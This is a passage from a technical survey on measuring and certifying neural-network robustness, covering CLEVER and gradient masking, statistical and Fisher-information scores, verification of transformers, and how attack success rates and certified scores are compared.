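|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.767 | 0.357 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.628 | 0.524 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| MobileNet | 0.837 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

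For the least likely target, the attack ranks ResNet-50 above Inception-v3, but CLEVER ranks it below. For random targets, CLEVER reverses the attack's ranking of all three networks. Either ranking could be wrong. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the score and the attack distance may mean that a better attack exists, but a loose Lipschitz bound would produce the same gap.

They also took higher scores on defended networks as evidence that the defences had worked. On MNIST, defensive distillation raised the untargeted ℓ2 score by 20%, from 0.721 to 0.865, but raised the attack distance by only 3%, from 1.500 to 1.548. Bounded ReLUs raised the score to 0.833 but lowered the attack distance to 1.337. On CIFAR-10, both the scores and the attack distances rose with distillation and fell with bounded ReLUs.

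### Goodfellow's staircase

CLEVER relies on gradients, so gradient masking can mislead it as it misleads gradient attacks. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed this with a staircase function,

h(x) = ⌈cx⌉/c,

which rounds each input value up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, the steps are as fine as the grey levels of an ordinary image, so a developer can put the staircase in front of a fragile network and the network will work almost as before. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random point falls exactly on a jump with probability zero. Every gradient in the sample is therefore zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

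For the two-neuron network at (1, 0), the staircase changes the distance of 0.75 by less than 0.004. CLEVER with R = 5 would record 512,000 zeros and return 5, its maximum score.

A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem behind CLEVER does not apply to it. Goodfellow answered this objection by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the function a Lipschitz constant. If the ramps take up one hundred-millionth of each step, about 99% of CLEVER runs on the two-neuron network would miss every ramp and still return 5. The Lipschitz constant would be 200 million, so the theorem would guarantee a radius of only 0.0000000075. A score of 5 is far above this lower bound, which CLEVER is supposed to estimate, and well above the true distance.

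The same failure can occur in ordinary networks without a staircase. A sigmoid neuron with a very large input has a gradient so close to zero that the computer may round it to exactly zero. Goodfellow calls such failures silent because a user cannot tell from a high score whether the network is robust or the gradients have disappeared.

### The reply

CLEVER's developers responded the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), arguing that designers should use the score on networks whose workings they know. For a rounding step h, such as the staircase, they replace h(x) with x when they compute the gradient, since the two are close. Athalye and colleagues had used the same substitution against thermometer encoding.

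They tested it on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images and two transformations that hide gradients. One cut each colour value from eight bits to three, and the other compressed the image as a JPEG. The average scores fell by 19% to 28%. For random targets, the score fell from 0.356 without a transformation to 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with compression. They conclude that neither transformation made the network more robust, and the substitution prevented the inflated scores that Goodfellow had predicted.

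The correction works only if the evaluator knows it is needed. An evaluator who overlooks the rounding step, or receives the network from someone who doesn't mention it, still gets the inflated score. Anyone who checked the gradients would easily notice exact zeros at all 512,000 points, but would not so easily notice gradients that are merely too small at most points.

Weng and colleagues make two further arguments about undetected masking. First, they argue that a saturated softmax cannot affect CLEVER because it uses the raw scores. This is true for the final layer, but a saturated sigmoid neuron inside the network still blocks the gradient. Second, they argue that random sampling is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients around the input. The samples do land far from the input, but this doesn't help if the masking extends throughout the network, as it does with the staircase.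 They claim that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", and undetected masking is such a failure.

The substitute gradients belong to a network without the rounding step, so their maximum is not a Lipschitz constant of the network being evaluated. The result may be a sensible estimate, but the lower-bound theorem doesn't justify it.

Weng and colleagues also introduced a second-order version for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the gradient at the input itself and samples only the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. If b is the norm of the gradient at the input and a now stands for the largest curvature nearby, the margin after a change of size r is at least

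g(x₀) − b·r − ½a·r².

Setting this to zero gives the radius. With a margin of 1.5, a gradient norm of 2 and a curvature of 1, the radius is 0.65. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the two versions gave similar average scores, 0.057 and 0.051 for the least likely target and 0.024 and 0.026 for the runner-up. These scores were about four to seven times smaller than the attack distances. The agreement between the versions does little to rule out gradient masking, since both depend on the same backward pass.

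### Measuring how common failures are

The minimum distortion depends only on the closest adversarial example. Someone worried about random disturbances, such as sensor noise, may care more about how many nearby inputs the network gets wrong. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) measures this as the probability that the network violates a property, such as keeping the same class, on a random input from a chosen region.

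This probability can differ between inputs with the same minimum distortion. In the two-neuron network, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both have a minimum ℓ∞ distortion of 0.75. But at radius 0.8, the network gives the wrong answer on 1.07% of the square around (1, 0) and 0.39% of the square around (−1, 0). The wrong answers lie along one side of the first square and in two corners of the second.

Plain random sampling can estimate shares of this size, but in deep networks with many inputs the share may be less than one in a billion. Webb and colleagues therefore adapted multi-level splitting, a method for rare events that goes back to the 1950s. It reaches the rare event through a series of more common ones:

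1. Draw 10,000 random points from the region and compute the margin at each.
2. Keep the 10% with the lowest margins, and note the highest margin among them as the current level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 points again.
4. Move each copy in 1,000 small random steps, and reject any step that leaves the region or raises the margin above the level.
5. Repeat from the second step until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

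If six rounds each keep 10% of the points and 40% of the points in the seventh have a margin of zero or less, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. Plain sampling would need an average of about 2.5 million points to find one failure. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it needs no gradients and works for any architecture. If no failures exist, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and reports zero once the running estimate drops below a chosen threshold.

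A nonzero result comes with an actual violation that anyone can check. A result of zero is only a statistical conclusion.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small collision-detection network, for which formal verifiers had already checked 500 properties and found that 172 could be violated. Multi-level splitting found a violation for all 172 and reported zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion points missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. On a 40-layer CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for both methods to work.

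They also tracked an MNIST network while it trained with Wong and Kolter's certified bound at radii up to 0.1. The failure probability fell even at radius 0.2, beyond the radii used in training, but at radius 0.3 the network became less robust after about 20 passes through the data. Certified accuracy at radius 0.1 would not have shown either change.

Random sampling is a poor substitute for an attacker, though, and the difference grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 equally weighted inputs, and lowering every input by 0.05 flips its answer. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, an attacker needs only half the permitted change. A random point in the same region raises some inputs and lowers others, so the changes mostly cancel, and the probability that it flips the answer is less than 10⁻¹³⁸. Webb and colleagues treated any probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero in their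 MNIST training experiment, so this classifier would count as robust by that standard.

They acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary, and that the set of adversarial examples may even have probability zero. A low failure probability is good evidence that a network withstands random disturbances of the kind sampled, but it provides little evidence about the minimum distortion.

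### Tower robustness

Webb and colleagues measure one region at a time. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) proposes a single figure, tower robustness, for a whole distribution of inputs. It is the probability that the network correctly classifies a random point within a stated radius of a random input, or equivalently, the network's average accuracy on such points. The name comes from the tower law, a rule in probability for finding an overall average by averaging within each group and then across the groups.

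Tower robustness is never lower than robust accuracy, and it can be far higher. On a test set containing only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the two-neuron network has a tower robustness of 99.3% at radius 0.8, but its robust accuracy is zero because each input has an adversarial example within that radius.

To estimate the figure with a guarantee, Mu and Lim first test whether the failure rate around each input is at most a threshold κ. They use an exact binomial test because the usual approximations become unreliable when failures are rare. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% chance of error, an input passes if 299 random points produce no failures. If P is the probability that an input passes and α is the test's error rate, tower robustness lies between

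(1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α) and 1 − κ + κP/(1 − α).

These bounds can be far apart, at about 80% and 99.9% when κ = 1%, α = 5% and 90% of inputs pass. The lower bound covers the case where the network fails at every point around the inputs that didn't pass, and the upper bound covers the case where its failure rate around those inputs is barely above the threshold. The ordinary average over the samples is an unbiased estimate of tower robustness, but it varies from one set of samples to the next.

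### Scores from ordinary test images

ROBY and RDI use the network's internal representation of unaltered test images and need neither gradients nor random points. Both scores are based on the assumption that a network is harder to fool if it groups images of the same class tightly and keeps the classes far apart.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) propose *ROBY*, a robustness score that combines statistics on the spread within classes and the distance between classes. They tested it on ten architectures, including AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet, and report that it matches the success rate of a strong gradient attack while taking 1% as long.

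*RDI* (2025) criticises ROBY for combining two distances of different typical sizes, which makes its scores hard to compare across networks. RDI, the Robustness Difference Index, takes a vector of features from near the end of the network for each test image. It averages the vectors of the images that the network assigns to each class, which gives a centre for that class. The within-class distance W is the average distance from an image's vector to its class centre, and the between-class distance D is the average distance from a class centre to the mean of all the centres. The score is

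RDI = (D − W) / max(D, W).

RDI runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more robust network. For the two-neuron network with the test inputs (1, 0), (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) and (−1, 0), the scores for class A are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Using the network's two scores as the features, W is 0.25 and D is 0.75, so RDI is 0.67. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change RDI, which is an advantage over the raw margin.

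But the formula contains no distance between inputs. Any two networks that give the same features on the test images have the same RDI, however they classify other inputs. A tiny misclassified region beside a test image would hardly change a smoothed radius and would not change RDI at all. RDI can therefore be useful only if, in the networks people train, tight, well-separated classes tend to go with large distances to the nearest misclassified input.

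The evidence for this is a correlation with attack success. *RDI* covers seven image architectures, from AlexNet to a vision transformer, on five datasets, and several speech-recognition networks. It reports that its score correlates more strongly with attack success than ROBY does, and takes on average one thirtieth of the time of a PGD evaluation. The attacks were not always strong. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025 with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Ten such steps change each pixel value by at most 0.025, so unless the attack began at a random point, it used at most a quarter of the permitted radius. Square Attack was limited to 200 queries per image on CIFAR-10, compared with up to 5,000 in AutoAttack.

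### The Fisher-information measure

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measure how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change as the input moves. For a small change δ, they approximate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, by ½ δᵀFδ. The matrix F is the Fisher information at the input:

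F(x) = Σ pₖ (∇log pₖ)(∇log pₖ)ᵀ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k and the sum runs over all classes. The largest eigenvalue of F describes the worst direction. The measure has two forms. R_norm is the average of this eigenvalue over a set of images, and a lower value suggests more robustness. R_spec is the average of its reciprocal, and a higher value suggests more robustness.

Both forms depend on how confident the network is. With two classes, the eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the margin's gradient. For the two-neuron network at (1, 0), the eigenvalue is 0.60. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gradient ten times longer, but it also pushes p so close to 1 that the eigenvalue falls to 0.00012. The network looks almost 5,000 times more robust, although none of its answers or distances has changed. At (−1, 0) the gradient is zero, so the eigenvalue is zero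 and its reciprocal is infinite, although the true distance there is 0.75.

A few confident images can therefore dominate the average of the reciprocals, which may explain some of the results that Zhang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10:

| Network | R_norm (lower is better) | R_spec (higher is better) | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
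| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, scores as more robust than ResNet18 under R_norm but less robust under R_spec. When Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet18 on medical images, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the network scored as least robust on the medical images under R_norm but most robust on them under R_spec.

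They also derived a theoretical ranking of the four architectures that placed VGG16 second from the bottom, but in the experiment VGG16 came first on every measure. For the theoretical ranking, they bounded the eigenvalue by the product of the layers' squared norms. This bound can become extremely loose with depth, so it is a weak basis for ranking architectures. On one CIFAR-100 network, computing R_norm from the gradients took about three times as long as the PGD attack, so the measure doesn't always save time.

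### Agreement with attacks

ROBY, RDI and the Fisher-information measure are all computed without running an attack, and their developers call them attack-independent. But the evidence that these scores measure robustness is their agreement with attacks, so it is only as reliable as those attacks. If gradient masking or a low step limit makes the attacks fail, a score can agree closely with their results and still be wrong about how robust the networks are.

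On CIFAR-10, how well the Fisher-information measure agrees with attack results depends on the attack. R_spec ranks the four networks in the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could replace that attack to some extent. But PGD succeeded more often on every network, and it ranks ViT-B-16 last, which neither form of the measure does. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because they had used a different attack in training. The more successful attack is the better guide to robustness, because each success is an adversarial example that the other attack may have missed.

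The same problem affects their comparison of ResNet18 before and after training on Carlini–Wagner adversarial examples. Training reduced R_norm by 66% and the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack by 68%, which they present as close agreement. PGD still succeeded on 87% of the images. A stricter test would compare a score with exact answers on networks small enough for a complete verifier, as Webb and colleagues did with the collision-detection properties.

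## Measuring transformers and language models

Most of the measurements so far were for networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain self-attention layers, where the weights in each sum depend on the input. This makes Lipschitz bounds and layer-by-layer ranges harder to compute.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. A self-attention layer receives one such vector per token. From the vector at position i it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, using three weight matrices. Its output at that position is

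yᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where the weights pᵢⱼ are the softmax, over all positions j, of qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, and d is the length of a query. A change to the input therefore alters the queries, the keys and the values at once, and the layer multiplies them together.

### No global Lipschitz constant

Kim and colleagues, in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), proved that this kind of attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, in ℓ2, ℓ∞ or any other p-norm. Three tokens are enough to show why. Let each token be a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and let the three numbers be t, s and −s. The output for the first token is

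y(t) = (t·e^(t²) + s·e^(st) − s·e^(−st)) / (e^(t²) + e^(st) + e^(−st)).

At t = 0, all three weights are 1/3 and the output is zero. Raising t slightly moves weight from −s to s, which changes the output more when those two tokens are further apart. The slope at t = 0 is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Because s can be arbitrarily large, no single constant bounds the slope for every input. Kim and colleagues' general proof also sets one token to zero, and shows that some of the layer's slopes grow in proportion to the variance of the other tokens.

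The constant becomes finite once the inputs have a maximum size. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives such a bound, due to Castin and colleagues, and argues that the restriction matters little in practice because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But a finite bound can still be too large to be useful. In the example, if tokens can be as large as r, the constant is at least (1 + 2r²)/3. Twelve layers with a constant of 67 each would give a product bound of nearly 10²². The bounds that Luo and colleagues review grow with both the length of the text and the size of the inputs. Developers can train a transformer to have a small global constant, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that this reduces accuracy and certifies only small radii.

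### Carrying ranges through attention

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended linear bounds to attention. The main new difficulty is what they call cross-nonlinearity: attention multiplies or divides two quantities that both vary with the input. Two lines can enclose a ReLU, but a product of two variables needs two planes. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x − l)(y − m) cannot be negative, so

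xy ≥ m·x + l·y − l·m.

The right-hand side is linear, so the program can substitute it backwards to the input as before. The same argument with the upper limit of y gives an upper plane. The largest error of either plane is the width of x's range times the width of y's, so doubling both ranges quadruples the error, whereas doubling a ReLU's input range only doubles its error. Ranges inflated by earlier layers therefore increase the error more here than at a ReLU.

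Bounding the softmax requires similar care. Suppose a token attends to two positions whose scores, s₁ and s₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first weight is e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)). A program that bounds the numerator and denominator separately ignores that e^(s₁) appears in both, so it gets an upper limit of 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + e^(s₂−s₁)) before bounding it gives the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88.

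Zonotopes are an alternative to planes. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines a zonotope as the set of points

c + β₁G₁ + … + β_q G_q, with every βⱼ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each Gⱼ is a fixed vector. Two neurons that depend on the same input share the same β, so opposite effects cancel. For the two-neuron network at (1, 0), x1 is 1 + εβ₁ and x2 is εβ₂. Up to radius 0.5 both neurons stay on, β₂ drops out of their sum, and the margin is 1.5 + 2εβ₁. Its minimum, 1.5 − 2ε, is exact.

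Products don't fit this form, because a zonotope can only hold terms that are linear in β. If x = 2 + β and y = 2 − β, the product is 4 − β², which lies between 3 and 4. Intervals would put it between 1 and 9. The program replaces −β² with its range, −1 to 0, and represents that range with a new β. The bounds are still 3 and 4, but the result no longer includes how the product depends on x and y, so the program can't use that dependence to cancel anything in later layers.

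In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT, which has zonotope rules for both the softmax and the dot product. Its certified radii were on average 28 times larger than the best earlier ones. It also certified long sentences against an attacker who may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer.

### How far the proofs reach in 2026

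The transformers in the 2026 verification competition are still small. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three, each with three attention heads. The designers shrank them and replaced layer normalisation, the usual way of rescaling values inside a transformer, with a simpler operation. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. The permitted ℓ∞ change is 1/255, or one grey level per value. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 queries on these networks. As in the CIFAR-100 set, the designers had left out the easier queries that plain linear bounds could prove.

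*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at a much larger scale. It applies a zonotope method to BERT-tiny, a two-layer sentence classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and to GPT-2, a 12-layer language model from 2019 with 124 million. For GPT-2, it tries to certify that the most likely next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. Working out how the scores of all 50,257 possible next tokens respond to the input would take too much computation, so the method does this for only a limited number of them. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 text samples.

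The certificates depend on a safety factor that the researchers calibrated by experiment, so this is not a strict lower bound. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples but produced two false certificates. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no false certificates in 450 tests on the two models. However, only 20 of those tests were of GPT-2 certificates at radius 0.002, and finding no errors in 20 tests is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

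Other recent work is narrower in scope or still at the proposal stage. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) certifies a single attention head of GPT-2. It points out that nobody has established an order of accuracy (how fast the error shrinks as the input region gets smaller) for transformer verifiers based on linear bounds or zonotopes. In September 2026 the group behind NeuralSAT proposed ZonoGPT, aimed at large GPT models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the whole field as being at a very early stage.

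Memory is another obstacle. Standard programs for interval and linear bounds keep a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits both across several processors, as developers do when training large models. This lets larger networks fit in memory but doesn't tighten the bounds.

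### What counts as a small change to a text

A certified radius of 0.002 around a word's embedding is hard to interpret because people enter text, and most points near the embedding don't correspond to any word. If no other token's embedding lies within that radius, the certificate doesn't cover any change of wording.

Counting the tokens that differ gives a distance between texts, but texts separated by a small distance can have different meanings. Adding the single word "not" to "this drug is safe" reverses the correct answer, while a paraphrase can change every word without changing the answer. The minimum distortion is a useful measure only if small changes to the text don't change the correct answer.

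Checking every nearby text is also infeasible, because the number of token sequences grows exponentially with length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* observes. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a ten-token sentence has about half a million variants with one token replaced and more than 100 billion with two replaced.

Researchers who test changes by sampling still have to choose a scale for the strength of those changes. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) tests GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with six kinds of change to text, including random characters, neighbouring-key typos and random words. The strength p is the probability that each unit, such as a character or word, changes. At p = 0.1, word substitution alters about one word in ten, while character substitution alters about four in ten five-letter words, because each has five chances to change. Two models tested at the same p are therefore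 tested at the same difficulty only if the kind of change is also the same.

One can also build a region from sentences that share a meaning. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes paraphrases of a sentence, draws a box around the values they produce at one layer of GPT-2, and passes the box through the computation that follows as a zonotope. The box contains the values for every paraphrase in the collection, but it may not contain those for a paraphrase the researchers didn't think of.

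### What safeNLP verifies

The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses such boxes. It grew out of work on verifying text classifiers by Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues. One half concerns users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other half concerns medical questions, where bad advice could do harm. The designers sort the sentences in each half into a positive and a negative class and build the queries as follows:

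1. They alter each positive sentence by changing characters or words, and have a language model, Vicuna, reword it.
2. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the altered sentences into vectors, which have 30 dimensions in the benchmark.
3. They take the smallest box that contains these vectors.
4. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that a classifier assigns every point in the box to the positive class.

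The verifier analyses only the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, or about 4,200 weights and constants in all. Sentence-BERT computes the vectors before the proof begins, so the proof doesn't limit where it would place the vector of a rewording that the designers didn't generate. If that vector falls outside the box, the guarantee doesn't apply.

All 1,080 queries in the benchmark concern positive sentences. A classifier that called every sentence positive would pass them all, so the share of queries proved means little without the accuracy on negative sentences. The proofs are most useful if the classifier serves as a filter in front of a larger system, as its designers suggest. A developer could then guarantee that the filter recognises every rewording whose vector lies in the box, but not that the chatbot behind it replies truthfully.

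### Open-ended answers and attack success rates

A language model has a margin for each next token, which the GPT-2 certificates use, but an answer may be hundreds of tokens long. Proving that the whole answer stays the same would require a certificate at every step. If each step independently had a 99% chance of passing, only 37% of 100-token answers would pass. Requiring an identical answer is also too strict, since two answers can differ in every word and be equally acceptable.

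Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack gets the model to do something it shouldn't, such as comply with a prohibited request. A genuine success, like an adversarial example for an image classifier, proves that the model can fail on that request. If every recorded success is genuine, the rate is a lower bound on the share of those requests on which the model can fail, and a better attack could raise the rate.

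The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, since most language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose model A fails on every request with a probability of 2% per attempt. Model B fails half the time on one request in ten and never on the others. If the attempts are independent, the expected rates are:

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
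| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Model A looks safer than the other model after one attempt but far less safe after a hundred. Both figures are correct, but one model's rate at one attempt can't be compared with the other's rate at a hundred.

A person or another model also has to judge whether each answer counts as a success, and judges make mistakes. If a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, then when the true success rate is 2%, the recorded rate is 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the recorded successes are false. Repeated attempts make this worse. With independent errors of 5% per attempt, a model that never fails would have a recorded success rate of 99% after 100 attempts. In that case the recorded rate isn't even a valid lower bound, so evaluators need to check recorded successes before they count them.

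The choice of requests matters as much. Attack success rates are lower on requests that most models refuse firmly than on borderline ones, and they are noisy when the list is short. If two equally vulnerable models are each tested on a separate random sample of 100 requests, a gap as large as 10 successes against 15 arises by chance in more than one comparison in four.

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the requests, the number of attempts and the rules for success are the same, and if the judge errs equally often on both models. Even under identical rules, a judge might wrongly flag 5% of one model's harmless answers and 1% of another's, which would create a gap of up to four points between equally safe models. The attack may also suit one model better, for example because the attack's developers tuned it on that model. Evaluators can remove part of the problem by publishing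 the number of attempts and successes for each request instead of one overall rate. Readers could then estimate the rate for any smaller number of attempts and see whether the failures come from a few requests or from all of them.

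## Comparing the scores of different networks

Attack success rates are comparable only if the tests match. Certified scores must also be compared carefully, because a certified radius or certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Even two networks that give the same output for every input can receive different certified scores.

### Equal functions, unequal scores

ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, produces such pairs deliberately. Given a network and a property, it rewrites the network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that stable neurons speed up verification significantly, and ReluSplitter removes this advantage. Li and Nguyen wanted to reuse old benchmarks that could not separate modern verifiers because they had become too easy or were too hard. Ladner and colleagues describe the resulting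 benchmark set in the 2026 competition. It has 120 queries on a mixture of original and rewritten networks, and the rewritten ones have a time limit three times as long.

One can do something similar to the two-neuron network by hand. Suppose a neuron receives v and outputs max(0, v). Replace it with

max(0, 1 + p − q), where p = max(0, v − 1) and q = max(0, 1 − v).

The sum 1 + p − q always equals v. For example, if v is 1.3, then p is 0.3, q is 0 and the sum is 1.3. Doing this to both neurons gives a network with two hidden layers instead of one. Every output stays the same, so the exact distance at (1, 0) is still 0.75.

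The certified radius does change. In the original network, both neurons are stable up to radius 0.5. In the rewritten one, each p and q receives exactly zero at the input (1, 0), so all four are unstable at every radius above zero. CROWN's lower line for p is then zero and its upper line for q is ½(1 − v) + ε, so each rewritten neuron outputs at least ½ + ½v − ε. The two values of v add up to 2·x1, which gives

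g(x) ≥ 0.5 + x1 − 2ε ≥ 1.5 − 3ε.

CROWN therefore certifies 0.75 on the original network but only 0.5 on the rewritten one, where no other choice of slopes gives more. A complete verifier would find 0.75 for both, but it would have to split neurons in the rewritten network to do so.

### A ranking that depends on the verifier

The same effect can reverse the order of networks used in practice. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained several CIFAR-10 networks with their developers' published settings for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. One used plain interval training (IBP), another used SABR, and a third used MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted sum of the interval bound on the loss and the loss on an adversarial example. The last column of the table gives the developers' own results from complete verification.

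| Training | Proved by linear bounds | Accuracy under attack | Proved by a complete verifier, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | not given |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 62.84% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 63.24% |

Linear bounds alone give the IBP network the highest score of the three, but it is almost certainly the least robust. An attack reduced its accuracy to 57.50%, so its robust accuracy can be no higher, while complete verifiers proved over 62% for the original SABR and MTL-IBP networks. The retrained copies are not identical to the originals, but their ordinary accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point. The IBP network scored highest under linear bounds because interval training keeps the ranges narrow, which lets even a simple verifier prove robustness for most of the inputs on which the network is robust.

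Kaulen and colleagues also checked how similarly the two kinds of verifier rank networks trained by the same method. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.76 over twelve groups of networks. It was 1 for IBP at radius 8/255 but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. No group had more than 13 networks, so the correlation for each group is rough.

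Mu and Lim point out that ranking networks by how well they withstand an attack can also mislead, especially if the developers of one network used the same attack in training.

### Unresolved images

A complete verifier's result is independent of the bounds only if the verifier finishes. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide CNN-7 has seven layers with more neurons in each. The last column shows the highest possible robust accuracy, which is the certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out.

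| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
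| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but their ranges overlap, so either could be more robust. If the same share of each network's timed-out images were robust, the wide network would be ahead whenever that share exceeded 74%. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs.

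The upper ends of the ranges assume that the networks classify every timed-out image correctly. This is very likely, because Kaulen and colleagues count an image as robust only if every input within the radius gets the image's true label. A misclassified image is therefore its own counterexample, and a verifier can refute the property by running the network once. The totals are consistent with this. CNN-7 misclassifies 16.46% of the images at 2/255, and the verifier neither proved nor timed out on 27.38%, which is enough to include every misclassified image. If some timed-out images were misclassified, the upper ends would be lower. About 60% of the wide network's timeouts would have to be misclassified images for it to be behind for certain.

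These pairs show that an equal time limit can affect two networks unequally, since the wide network at 2/255 had more than twice as many timeouts as the narrower one. The networks in each pair differ in width, so the pairs provide no evidence about depth. The 2,994 timeouts in the table took about 35 days of computing in total, so raising the limit much further would require a lot more computing time.

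A shorter time limit is sometimes enough to rank networks. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds for CIFAR-10 networks of the standard width, the same networks came out best. The time needed to verify the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Norm, units and radius

The ranking of two networks can depend on the norm. Suppose both networks are linear near an input and have a margin of 1 there. The gradient of the margin is (1, 1) for the first and (1.5, 0) for the second. In ℓ∞, their distances to the decision boundary are 0.5 and 0.67, so the second network is more robust. In ℓ2, the distances are 0.71 and 0.67, so the first network is more robust.

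The units of the radius can cause confusion even within one norm. Many image classifiers rescale pixel values before the first layer, for example by dividing them by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 8/255 for pixels between 0 and 1 becomes about 0.125 after rescaling. A reader who takes 0.125 for a change in the original pixel values would think the test allowed changes four times as large as it did.

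The choice of radius matters even when the norm and units are the same. The table gives exact robust accuracies for two invented networks, P and Q.

| Radius | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 66% |
| 0.03 | 25% | 54% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 40% |

The curves cross at a radius of about 0.017. P is the better choice if changes stay below that, and Q is better if they may be larger. A leaderboard with one fixed radius per dataset, such as RobustBench, would correctly rank P above Q if its radius were 0.01, and Q above P if it were 0.03.

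### Ordinary accuracy and the choice of images

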